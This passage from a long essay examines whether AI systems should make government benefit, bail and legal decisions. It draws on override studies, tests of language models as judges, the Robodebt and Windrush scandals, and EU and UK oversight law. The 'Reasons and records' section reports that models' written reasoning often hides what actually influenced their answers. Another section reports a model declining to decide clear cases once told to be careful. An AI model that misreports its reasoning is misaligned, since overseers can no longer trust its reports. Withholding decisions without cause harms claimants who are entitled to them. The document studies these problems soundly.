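Those gains came from a simulation in which the algorithm made the final decisions. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova cite several studies showing that bail tools in actual use rarely produced the promised fall in detention, largely because judges varied so much in whether they followed the advice.

Fogliato and colleagues' own study is more favourable to human discretion. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the staff of its child-abuse hotline a predictive model that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. Workers then decided whether to investigate. They took some notice of the model. The share of cases investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those the model rated most at risk of removal from home, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. The county later discovered that database queries had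 wrongly returned zeros, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score.

The researchers recalculated the scores and found that workers had mostly not followed the faulty ones. Among cases with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was accurate. Besides seeing the score, workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records. They showed slight automation bias, or undue deference to a computer's output, where the tool required a supervisor's approval to close a case. Racial and economic disparities in their decisions were smaller than those the algorithm alone would have produced.

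However, the glitch was not random. Workers investigated the affected cases more often than similar ones, but if they had simply ignored the faulty scores, the rates would have been about the same. The zeros probably affected families whose circumstances looked worse in other ways, so the study is better evidence that workers noticed those circumstances than that they detected software errors.

A Swedish study has a stronger design. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, examined 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service in 2022. A predictive model estimated each jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months and recommended either a support programme or independent job search. Caseworkers overrode the recommendation in about 13.5% of cases. Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing whom they would meet, so each caseworker saw much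 the same mix of people.

Selective labels were a problem here too, because nobody can observe how a person sent on a programme would have done searching for work alone. Rambjer compared caseworkers who left more or fewer people to search alone, looked at how employment among those people differed, and extrapolated to a hypothetical caseworker who left everyone to search alone. This gave an estimate of what would have happened under the model's own choices. Caseworkers' overrides lowered the employment rate among people searching alone by 1.3 percentage points, which means caseworkers were worse than the model at reserving programmes for those who needed them. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the model.

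The model classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification, and the agency revised it in April 2023 because of its poor performance. A manual check had found that 20–25% of case files mentioned a job or course missing from the agency's registry, which was the source of the training data.

Caseworkers might have been trying to place the jobseekers whom a programme would help most, who are not necessarily those at greatest risk of long unemployment. The model predicted only the risk. When caseworkers gave good job prospects as their reason for an override, they did better than chance, so poor prediction does not explain the whole gap. But caseworkers who overrode the model more often also had lower employment among their jobseekers overall, which suggests that the typical override targeted neither group well. The model also recommended programmes to immigrants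 more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers corrected this by shifting places towards people born in Sweden. Employment among people born in Sweden fell as a result, while immigrants' employment did not change.

The American and Swedish findings are compatible. Fogliato and colleagues studied cases in which the software had malfunctioned, while Rambjer studied all overrides of software that was working as designed. People may well catch glaring faults and still make ordinary decisions worse by overriding the software.

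### Language models as judges and caseworkers

Bail and job placement decisions involve predicting an event that later happens or doesn't, but most public decisions require someone to apply a rule to facts. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on this kind of work by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experimenters varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. The judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and was not swayed by sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran could not get the model to behave like the judges by changing its instructions.

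AI models have made more consistent decisions than people in several experiments. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models were far more rigid than the people and far less noisy. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described another experiment, in which participants had to work out which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules completely consistently and made no mistakes.

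In hard cases, however, AI models can give different answers to the same question. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) turned 500 federal appeals in which the judges had split into short questions with two possible winners. It put each question to three models 20 times in identical words, on the settings that should vary least. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once in the 20 runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Later models may be steadier, but Sunstein's claim that algorithms cannot be noisy does not hold for these systems. The models picked the side that had won in court only 46% to 54% of the time. That accuracy is poor, but the questions were chosen because expert judges had disagreed about them, so it is little evidence of how the models would do on routine claims.

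Missing information is a problem in routine claims. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, worked with Colorado's labour department and used its training materials to write 250 questions about unemployment benefits. In 56% of the questions, they deliberately left out facts that a decision required, such as how serious a worker's misconduct was, so the right response was to ask for more information. All the systems received the relevant law and official guidance.

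| System | Correct when facts are complete | Correctly held back when facts are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary instructions | 84% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to hold back if facts are missing | 90% | 44% |
| GPT 5.2, ordinary instructions | 85% | 30% |
| GPT 5.2, told to hold back if facts are missing | 68% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a checklist procedure | 89% | 89% |

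With ordinary instructions, Sonnet 4.5 wrongly denied benefits in 68% of the cases with missing facts, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. Telling GPT 5.2 to be careful made it decline to decide many clear cases. The checklist procedure worked in separate stages, first listing everything the law required, then matching each item to a stated fact, and then reviewing the result before the system could decide. The same model scored 8% on incomplete cases without the checklist and 89% with it, so an agency that tests a bare model learns little about the system it might build. Afane and colleagues compared the AI systems only with one another, and nobody knows how Colorado's own adjudicators would have scored. Real files are also messier than the test cases, with conflicting accounts rather than just deleted facts.

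Scores depend heavily on which part of the job a test covers. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test on insurance claims, six models correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases. When they also had to get the amount right, their accuracy fell to between 48% and 73%. For a disabled resident waiting for home care, the number of hours matters as much as the approval. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a similar drop on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. GPT-4.1 reached 88.4% accuracy when it could consult legal materials, but the judges who read the models' written rulings found them well below the standard of a competent candidate. Posner, by contrast, thinks AI opinions can be hard to tell from human ones. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but an agency would need to check the reasoning as well as the result.

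### Is following the rule closely a merit?

Posner and Saran ask whether a model that follows the law more accurately than judges is a better judge or a worse one. Posner doubts that it is better, because law students also follow rules closely and few people would want them as judges. Judges have long said that their decisions follow from rules, while also responding to fairness and circumstance. Posner suggests that language models, which learn from published opinions, have picked up this official account but not how judges actually decide cases.

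There are good reasons for a benefits office to follow rules closely. The legislature chose the rule, and a claimant who reads it can predict the result. An official who bends it for sympathetic claimants is therefore harder on awkward and inarticulate ones. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy for the defendant was legally irrelevant to the appeal, and nothing suggests that the defendants who received leniency deserved it.

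On the other hand, the people who write rules cannot foresee every case. Dutch prosecutors who reduced a fine because a road sign was missing were probably doing what the lawmakers would have wanted. Legislatures often leave room for such judgment on purpose, with phrases such as "good cause" or "reasonable efforts". Katz and Zamir found that the models balanced law and justice badly. They largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would decide, reduced this problem only somewhat.

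Rigidity is therefore a merit when the lawmaker meant to settle the matter, but a fault when the law was meant to leave room for judgment. SSA's medical listings mostly settle the matter, while the law leaves room for judgment on the claim of the 58-year-old who has only ever lifted boxes. A human official's flexibility is valuable only if it responds to relevant differences between people, and much of the variation between asylum judges does not appear to reflect such differences.

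### When the right answer is a value judgement

Poland's disability boards must decide whether a person needs constant or long-term help because they cannot meet their "basic life needs" alone. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, gave fictional cases of autism, ADHD and similar conditions to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models. On average, psychologists found a need for help in 5.35 out of ten cases, physicians in 3.67 and the models in 3.57. The physicians and psychologists gave similar ratings of how well the people were functioning, but they disagreed about what "basic life needs" meant. The models and most physicians took the phrase to mean things like eating, washing and dressing, while most psychologists included communication and relationships.

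The models appear very accurate if physicians' decisions are treated as correct, but they appear to refuse too many people if psychologists' decisions are used instead. More data would not settle which group was right, because they disagree about what the state owes to someone who can dress but cannot hold a conversation. The samples were small, and different instructions might have changed the models' decisions. But an agency that bought one of these models would have adopted the physicians' standard for every applicant, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice.

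US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), such a query assumes that one correct answer exists and that the model can supply it, and critics have mostly challenged the second assumption. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues instead that producing fluent text is not in itself legitimate legal interpretation, whatever the answer. Higher test scores would not answer this objection, because it concerns the model's legitimacy as a decision-maker.

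Even when everyone agrees on the facts and the rule, someone has to decide which mistakes are worse. Sunstein's interview contrasts a system that pays a million deserving people and three undeserving ones with another that pays ten deserving people and a million undeserving ones. Real choices are closer than that. If two systems each decide 90% of claims correctly, but one errs only by refusing valid claims and the other only by paying invalid ones, a legislature could reasonably prefer either.

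Some cases will remain evenly balanced however carefully anyone examines them. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, a legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from a model and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed only in how much weight each argument received. Virginia's Supreme Court once removed a judge from office for settling a custody case by tossing a coin. Posner says of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". That preference has nothing to do with accuracy, since an evenly balanced case has no correct answer to measure a decision against.

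### What a fair trial would measure

SSA could test whether a language-model agent should decide initial disability claims by giving it old case files. This would be inexpensive, but like SSA's own quality checks, it would miss any records the examiner failed to collect. A fairer trial would use new applications and let both the examiner and the agent ask for missing records.

Before the trial, SSA would have to define a correct decision. For a claim that turns on a test result, the listing determines the answer. For other claims, a panel of experienced adjudicators could decide each case without knowing who had decided it before. The panel would need psychologists as well as physicians, and SSA should publish how often its members disagreed with one another. If they split on 15% of claims, no decider could meaningfully score much above the mid-eighties or low nineties, and a vendor's claim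 of 97% would mean that its system had learned the opinions of one group of panel members.

To measure noise, several examiners would decide the same claim separately, and the agent would decide it several times, with the evidence in a different order and the claimant's name changed. Those changes should not affect the decisions of either the examiners or the agent. The test should also check that both respond when a relevant fact changes, because a system that refused everyone would pass a test of consistency alone. The study should report wrongful refusals, wrongful awards and unnecessary delays separately, and break each down by group of claimants.

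Where later events can show who was right, as with bail or job placement, the trial also has to deal with selective labels. The cleanest way is to assign similar cases at random to different deciders and track everyone's outcomes. Governments can do this on a large scale. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes a randomised trial of an AI legal assistant that covered 1,559 judges in 118 courts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges. Judges trained to use the tool resolved more cases. Speed matters to people who have waited years for a hearing, but the number of resolved cases doesn't measure how many the judges resolved correctly.

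The trial should include officials alone, the AI system alone, and officials who can override the system, because Rambjer's results show that officials and software together can do worse than the software alone.

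## Who answers for a wrong decision?

Even the best decider in such a trial will get some claims wrong. At 95% accuracy, it would still make 110,000 mistakes a year on SSA's 2.2 million claims, and each person affected needs someone to take the mistake up with. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Mark Bovens, describes accountability as a process in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum, the forum judges the explanation, and consequences may follow. An agency that publishes every figure it holds is still not accountable if no one has the power to question it or impose consequences.

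| Step | Official | Agency | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A named person, though several may have shared the decision | A legal body that outlasts its staff | No legal standing, so somebody else must appear |
| Explanation | Answers questions, often from memory | Answers through documents, lawyers and senior staff | Can produce text or undergo tests |
| Judgement | A manager, tribunal or disciplinary body can find fault | A court, auditor or parliament can find fault | A forum can find the output wrong or unlawful |
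| Consequences | Reprimand, dismissal, prosecution | Compensation, lost powers, new leaders | Correction or withdrawal, which punishes nobody |

An AI system can take part in the middle of this process but not at the start or end. A tribunal can question a language-model agent or run test cases through a predictive model, and it can overturn either one's output. But the tribunal treats the system as evidence of what somebody else did.

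The table makes officials look more accountable than they are. When a disability claimant wins an appeal, the judge corrects the decision, but the examiner who made it may never hear about it. If many people had a part in a decision, it can be hard to find one who deserves the blame. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Bovens lists four ways the body reviewing the decision can respond. It can hold the organisation itself responsible, hold the person at the top responsible for everyone below, hold every member responsible for what the organisation did, or hold each person responsible for what they contributed. The last is the fairest, but it takes the most time and evidence.

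Forums are already short of time. *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Boughey, 2026) reports that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Claimants can now write a good appeal letter in a minute, but this helps them only if someone has time to read it.

### Gaps and crumple zones

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would create a "responsibility gap". People normally deserve blame for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. Suppose a language-model agent refuses a valid disability claim because it treats an odd phrase in a doctor's letter as a sign of fraud. The developers never programmed that reading, the agency didn't know about it, and the caseworker saw only the refusal, so each can truthfully deny having made the mistake.

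In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) imagines the same problem across a whole city. An AI system coordinates traffic, energy, policing and budgets, and officials let it set its own intermediate goals. Investment shifts towards neighbourhoods that are already doing well. The system is working as designed and nobody can point to a clearly wrong decision, but no single official can fully explain how it resolved its trade-offs. Santoro concludes that reviewing the system's outputs comes too late, because officials made the important choices when they approved its objectives.

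If that is right, the gap is narrower than it looks. The agency could not foresee one particular refusal, but it could foresee that the system would make some errors. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility disappears. They argue that these result from choices about how to design the technology and the institution, and that using AI does not make them unavoidable. The gap should be smallest with fixed rules, since a person wrote or approved each one.

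The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that when an automated system fails, the blame may fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over the system. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator shields the technology from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In a benefits office, the blame would most likely fall on the caseworker who signs off machine-written decisions all day.

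A common reply to both worries is that the agency chose the system, so a court or parliament can always make the agency answer for it. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of this reply, because the courts, a royal commission and several disciplinary bodies have all dealt with it.

### Robodebt

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Its software applied fixed rules, so nobody could blame its errors on an opaque model. The Department of Human Services took people's income from tax records, averaged it into fortnightly amounts, and compared these with the income they had reported when claiming benefits.

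Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and claimed benefits in the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the year's income over 26 fortnights makes it appear that the student earned A$1,000 in each, including the 13 spent on benefits. The program would therefore wrongly flag A$13,000 as undeclared income. Averaging is accurate for people with steady pay, but many people claim benefits because their pay isn't steady. The law required the department to use actual fortnightly income.

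The department then asked the person to explain the discrepancy, and imposed a debt on anyone who didn't supply enough information. Claims went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, so people might need a payslip from an employer that had long since closed. The department recovered money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reported that Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse who had just finished maternity leave, lost A$11,500 overnight even though she had agreed to a payment plan.

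The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach (2026), the judge who approved the final settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

Some officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 included the department's advice that the scheme would need a change in the law. By March, the proposal for Cabinet did not mention legal risk and falsely stated that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income.

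Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, told Social Services that averaging would be a last resort after manual checks. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* explains that this was implausible because the department expected 867,000 interventions over three years, and Withnell knew that it had the staff for fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year. Manual checks could have covered about a tenth of the cases.

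Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, took the proposal to Cabinet. In extracts that Beach quotes, the royal commission found that Morrison knew the proposal still involved averaging, didn't ask why the legal warning was no longer there, and so allowed Cabinet to be misled.

Once the scheme was running, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. People who appealed could win, but the department kept using the method against everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so one person's win did little to help the next. Claimants could contest a decision and get it changed, but the department faced little accountability because no forum made it explain why it kept making the same mistake.

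The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies, looked into the scheme in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* records that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled that investigation. According to the Australian Public Service Commission, Kathryn Campbell, who ran Human Services, failed that year to ensure that anyone sought legal advice. She also caused averaging to resume in August 2017 when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be inaccurate. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the in-house legal teams at both departments "compromised" (Neilson, 2023, *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*).

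The government finally asked the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, about the scheme in 2019. That November, claimants began a class action and the government abandoned averaging. It reduced the debts to zero in 2020 and settled the class action for about A$112 million in 2021.

That settlement looked generous until the royal commission published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The claimants could then allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to it. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation, and Beach approved the deal in June 2026. About 125,000 people will share the compensation, and the episode has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).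 The original budget package was meant to save A$1.7 billion.

Most payments will be small. People who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, lists October 2026 to March 2027 for fixed payments and mid-2028 for the start of individually assessed ones, so someone who received a false debt in 2016 may wait 12 years for payment.

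Individual officials have faced much less. The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 people had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Campbell accounted for 12 of the breaches and Renée Leon, Campbell's successor, for 13, including misrepresenting the department's legal position to the Ombudsman. The commission could not punish either because both had left, but for five years they have to disclose the findings, if asked, when they apply for public service work. The commission recommended reprimands, fines or demotions for the four who were still public servants, one of whom retired before a penalty was imposed. The commission's *Part A* explains that Parliament had to amend the law to allow findings about former agency heads.

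In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared four other people, including Campbell and Morrison. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, partly because key admissions its investigators had obtained were inadmissible in a criminal court. Investigators can often get a fuller explanation by compelling people to talk, but courts may then be unable to use the answers to punish them. De Somerville called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

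Reform has been slow too. *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, a joint ministerial statement by Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, says the government accepted all 56 of the royal commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Yet one of them, a consistent legal framework for automated government services, was still missing in April 2026, according to *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) by Kate Chaney, a member of parliament.

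Holding the agency liable works for refunds, but it works less well for damages that depend on an official's wrongdoing, unless a legislature makes agencies liable for their AI systems regardless of fault. Beach had little doubt that the government would have been liable for its officials' conduct, since they were employees doing their jobs and ministers had approved the scheme. But one of the claims in the new settlement was for misfeasance in public office, which requires an official who knew that an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. If a language-model agent had come up with income averaging and nobody had noticed, there would have been no such official. Claimants could still have sought their money back, because a claim to recover unjust payments doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. Taxpayers fund both refunds and damages, so these payments compensate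 victims better than they deter officials.

### Windrush

Britain's Windrush scandal did comparable harm without an algorithm. People who had settled in Britain from Commonwealth countries before 1973 had a right to stay, but many had never received documents to prove it. From 2012 the government pursued what ministers called a "hostile environment" for illegal immigrants, and over the next few years it made employers, landlords and public services check people's immigration status. Home Office officials asked these residents for documents covering decades, though the department had destroyed old landing cards that might have helped some of them. People lost jobs, homes and medical care, and the department later found that it had removed at least 83 people who had arrived before 1973.

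In both scandals, years passed between the first warnings and the end of the practice. Legal Action Group, a charity, described Windrush cases in a 2014 report, but the Home Office treated them as individual failures to produce paperwork. It could no longer ignore the pattern after newspaper reports in late 2017 and early 2018. Robodebt's errors were easier to prove as a group, because a ruling that averaging couldn't establish a debt applied in principle to every averaged debt, whereas each Windrush refusal depended on an official's opinion of a particular set of documents.

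Software made redress easier too. The Australian government could search its records for debts based on averaging, and it refunded or cancelled them without waiting for each person to complain. The Home Office had no such list, so its staff went through thousands of old files to find wrongful removals, and victims had to apply to a compensation scheme run by the department that had harmed them. By the end of August 2025, that scheme had paid £116 million on 3,501 claims, or about £33,000 per claim. The total had passed £127 million by March 2026, a Home Office minister told the House of Lords in reply to a question about inconsistent compensation decisions (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Individual assessment probably suits people who lost a home or a country better than a fixed sum would, but it brings back the inconsistency that caused trouble in the first place.

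Australia went further than Britain on sanctions. Amber Rudd resigned as Home Secretary in April 2018 for inadvertently misleading MPs about removal targets, rather than for the Windrush scandal itself, and was back in the cabinet before the end of the year. Wendy Williams's official review concluded in 2020 that the scandal was foreseeable and avoidable, but her task was to draw lessons, not to discipline individuals. This kind of failure can bring down a whole cabinet, as it did in the Netherlands in 2021 over childcare benefits. The difference between Australia and Britain seems to owe more to the royal commission's powers to compel evidence than to the use of a computer. Neither case suggests that officials answer promptly for their mistakes when no software is involved.

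### Who has to prove the mistake?

Robodebt and Windrush both made individuals disprove the state's assumptions, and a South African court has considered an automated version of the same problem. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with almost no means of support. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that regulations introduced in April 2022 moved all applications online. Software checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases, and in many cases its result was final. The checks could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money received on someone else's behalf.

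About 16 million people received the grant at first, but only 5.6 million did in 2022, a fall Gaffley attributes to the new application process. Some of those who lost the grant may not have met the rules, so the number of wrong refusals can't be worked out from the drop, but the government had estimated the target group at about 18.3 million. Applicants could appeal only online, so those who had trouble getting online in the first place faced the same problem again.

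The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the system. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those authorising automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled the appeal for 25 August 2026. Gaffley objects to treating a crude signal as conclusive and leaving people few ways to correct it, but does not regard automated decisions as inherently unlawful.

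Courts can make the same mistake. English law long presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office relied on its Horizon accounting system when it prosecuted branch managers for missing money, and the presumption left defendants looking for faults in software whose records the Post Office and its supplier controlled. Such a presumption may save time for a clock or a speed camera. It makes little sense for complicated software, because the party that holds the error logs can find a fault far more easily than the person it accuses. An agency that wants to rely on an AI system's output should have to produce evidence that the system was working.

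### Reasons and records

A forum needs true reasons, and people are not very good at supplying them. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Likewise, an examiner who refuses a claim just before lunch may sincerely cite the medical evidence, unaware that the time of day influenced the decision.

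Language models have shown a very similar weakness. In a study reported in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to pick A on new questions, but their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Models that reason at length before answering have the same weakness. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer in a 2025 test by Anthropic, the model's written reasoning disclosed its use of the hint about a quarter of the time.

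How well a decision can be explained depends on the kind of software used. A program with fixed rules can record exactly which rule produced a debt, and an averaging formula is easy to understand once it is disclosed. A predictive model's calculation may also be open to inspection, but "your score was 0.31" is not a legal reason for refusing help. A language-model agent writes reasons that read like an official's, so it is tempting to trust them as much.

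With complete records, an agency can trace and correct an AI system's past mistakes more thoroughly than an official's. Suppose an agency discovers in September that its language-model agent has been misreading a common hospital form since March. If the agency has kept every file, the exact model version and the model's instructions, it can find each decision that involved the form, rerun them all with the fault corrected, and write to everyone whose result changes. It would need to run each case several times, because a language model's output can vary between runs. An official who had misread the same form for six months could not list the affected claims from memory or say how each would otherwise have turned out.

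Schmitz and Bryson point out that digital systems do not automatically produce the necessary records or store them in a form that nobody can alter. The agency may not be able to rerun a decision if its supplier has retired the model.

The hardest questions for the Robodebt investigators were what officials understood and when. Complete records of the software would have shown how each debt arose, but not what officials said to each other about problems. Gordon de Brouwer, the Australian Public Service Commissioner, criticised officials who wrote "we need to discuss" in an email so that they could later deny knowing about a problem.

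### Does legitimate administration need human moral agents?

Schmitz and Bryson define a moral agent as someone who can be expected to take responsibility for their actions. They begin with the sociologist Max Weber's ideal official, who carries out lawful orders as if they matched the official's own convictions and in return takes little personal blame. They argue that this bargain works only if the official responds to rewards and penalties, as people do and software does not.

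Their next argument, which draws on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, is about moral variety: officials bring different outlooks to the same job and so correct one another. One caseworker is strict about evidence, another notices hardship, and a third reports the boss to the Ombudsman. An agency that replaces them with copies of a single system may carry out instructions better but be less able to resist bad ones. More accurate software would not solve this and might make it worse, because the agency would have less reason to keep the people who object.

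The opposing case is that the person affected needs a lawful decision, honest reasons and a way to get mistakes corrected, and that having a human decide guarantees none of these. Human moral agents designed Robodebt and ran the Home Office, and penalties had little effect on the officials who had already left. Differences in officials' moral judgment also disadvantage claimants who happen to get a strict caseworker, as the variation between asylum judges' decisions shows. Few people think a speeding fine is illegitimate because a computer calculated it, provided that they can challenge it and someone is responsible for the camera.

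Robodebt partly supports both sides. According to the Australian Public Service Commission, front-line and junior staff raised concerns and their seniors did not listen, so having staff who objected was not enough to prevent the harm. But the department could check fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand. To pursue 867,000 people without automatic averaging, it would have needed about ten times as many investigators, each of whom would have seen real payslips and could have complained, leaked or refused. Automation removed the need for those investigators and the safeguard they might have provided. Windrush is a reason not to rely too heavily on that safeguard, since Home Office staff dealt with people individually and the harm still continued for years.

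Schmitz and Bryson would allow AI in government as a tool if human lines of accountability stay clear, if the staff who use it can check that it is working, and if it doesn't weaken the agency's ability to carry out the law and provide long-term stability. On that view, a human need not calculate every payment, but a named person should have to approve the method, and the people who see its results should know enough to recognise a bad one and have the power to stop it.

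## Does human review make an AI decision safe?

Governments that want an AI system's speed but won't let it decide alone usually have the system recommend and an official decide. For example, a language-model agent might draft a denial of the warehouse worker's disability claim, and an examiner would sign it or change it. The examiner still has the formal authority to decide, but whether the worker is any safer depends on how many of the agent's mistakes the examiner catches and how many correct drafts the examiner makes wrong.

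### What the law asks for

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for consent, some contracts and decisions that EU or national law authorises, so a legislature can still let an agency automate these decisions.

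Because of the word "solely", an organisation might try to avoid the rule by letting a computer do the work and having a person sign the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, in the wording given by the law firm Michalsons. A low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and the judges feared a gap in legal protection if the score counted as mere preparation, according to the extracts in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, and Bristows' *Who is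 making the (automated) decisions?* explains that this protects people whether or not they invoke it.

By the same logic, if staff at a benefits office refuse nearly everyone a predictive model flags as a fraud risk, the flag itself counts as the decision, even if an official signs the letter. This extension is likely but not settled, because SCHUFA's score passed from one company to another. It would also depend on facts that few agencies collect. The CJEU took its description of how lenders used the scores from the referring German court (Verfassungsblog, 2023), but an agency would have to count how often its own staff depart from the model.

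The European Commission has since proposed loosening the prohibition, according to the digital-rights network EDRi (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states left that change out. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further and lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone, provided that they tell the person, accept representations, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which would include nearly every disability claim. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature shouldn't count as involvement in Britain either.

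The EU's AI Act puts duties on the people who build AI systems as well as those who use them. Under Article 14, a high-risk system must allow a person to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and override or stop it. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, take this to mean that the overseer also needs proper documentation and support. Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) set a start date of 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, policing and migration, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems that public authorities already have by then have until August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes their design first.

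Kastanas and Pavlidis explain that French law requires agencies to tell people how, and how much, an algorithm contributed to a decision, even if it only assisted an official. The requirement therefore applies without anyone having to settle whether the official or the algorithm really decided.

### Green's objection

All these rules, except the French one, assume that a person who reviews an AI system's output can tell when it is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world and found little evidence for that assumption. Twenty of them restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

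Green argues that an agency buys a predictive model because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own. Staff tend to trust the model too much in some cases and too little in others. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode advice to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Popular remedies haven't solved these problems. Training reduces over-reliance but doesn't remove it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

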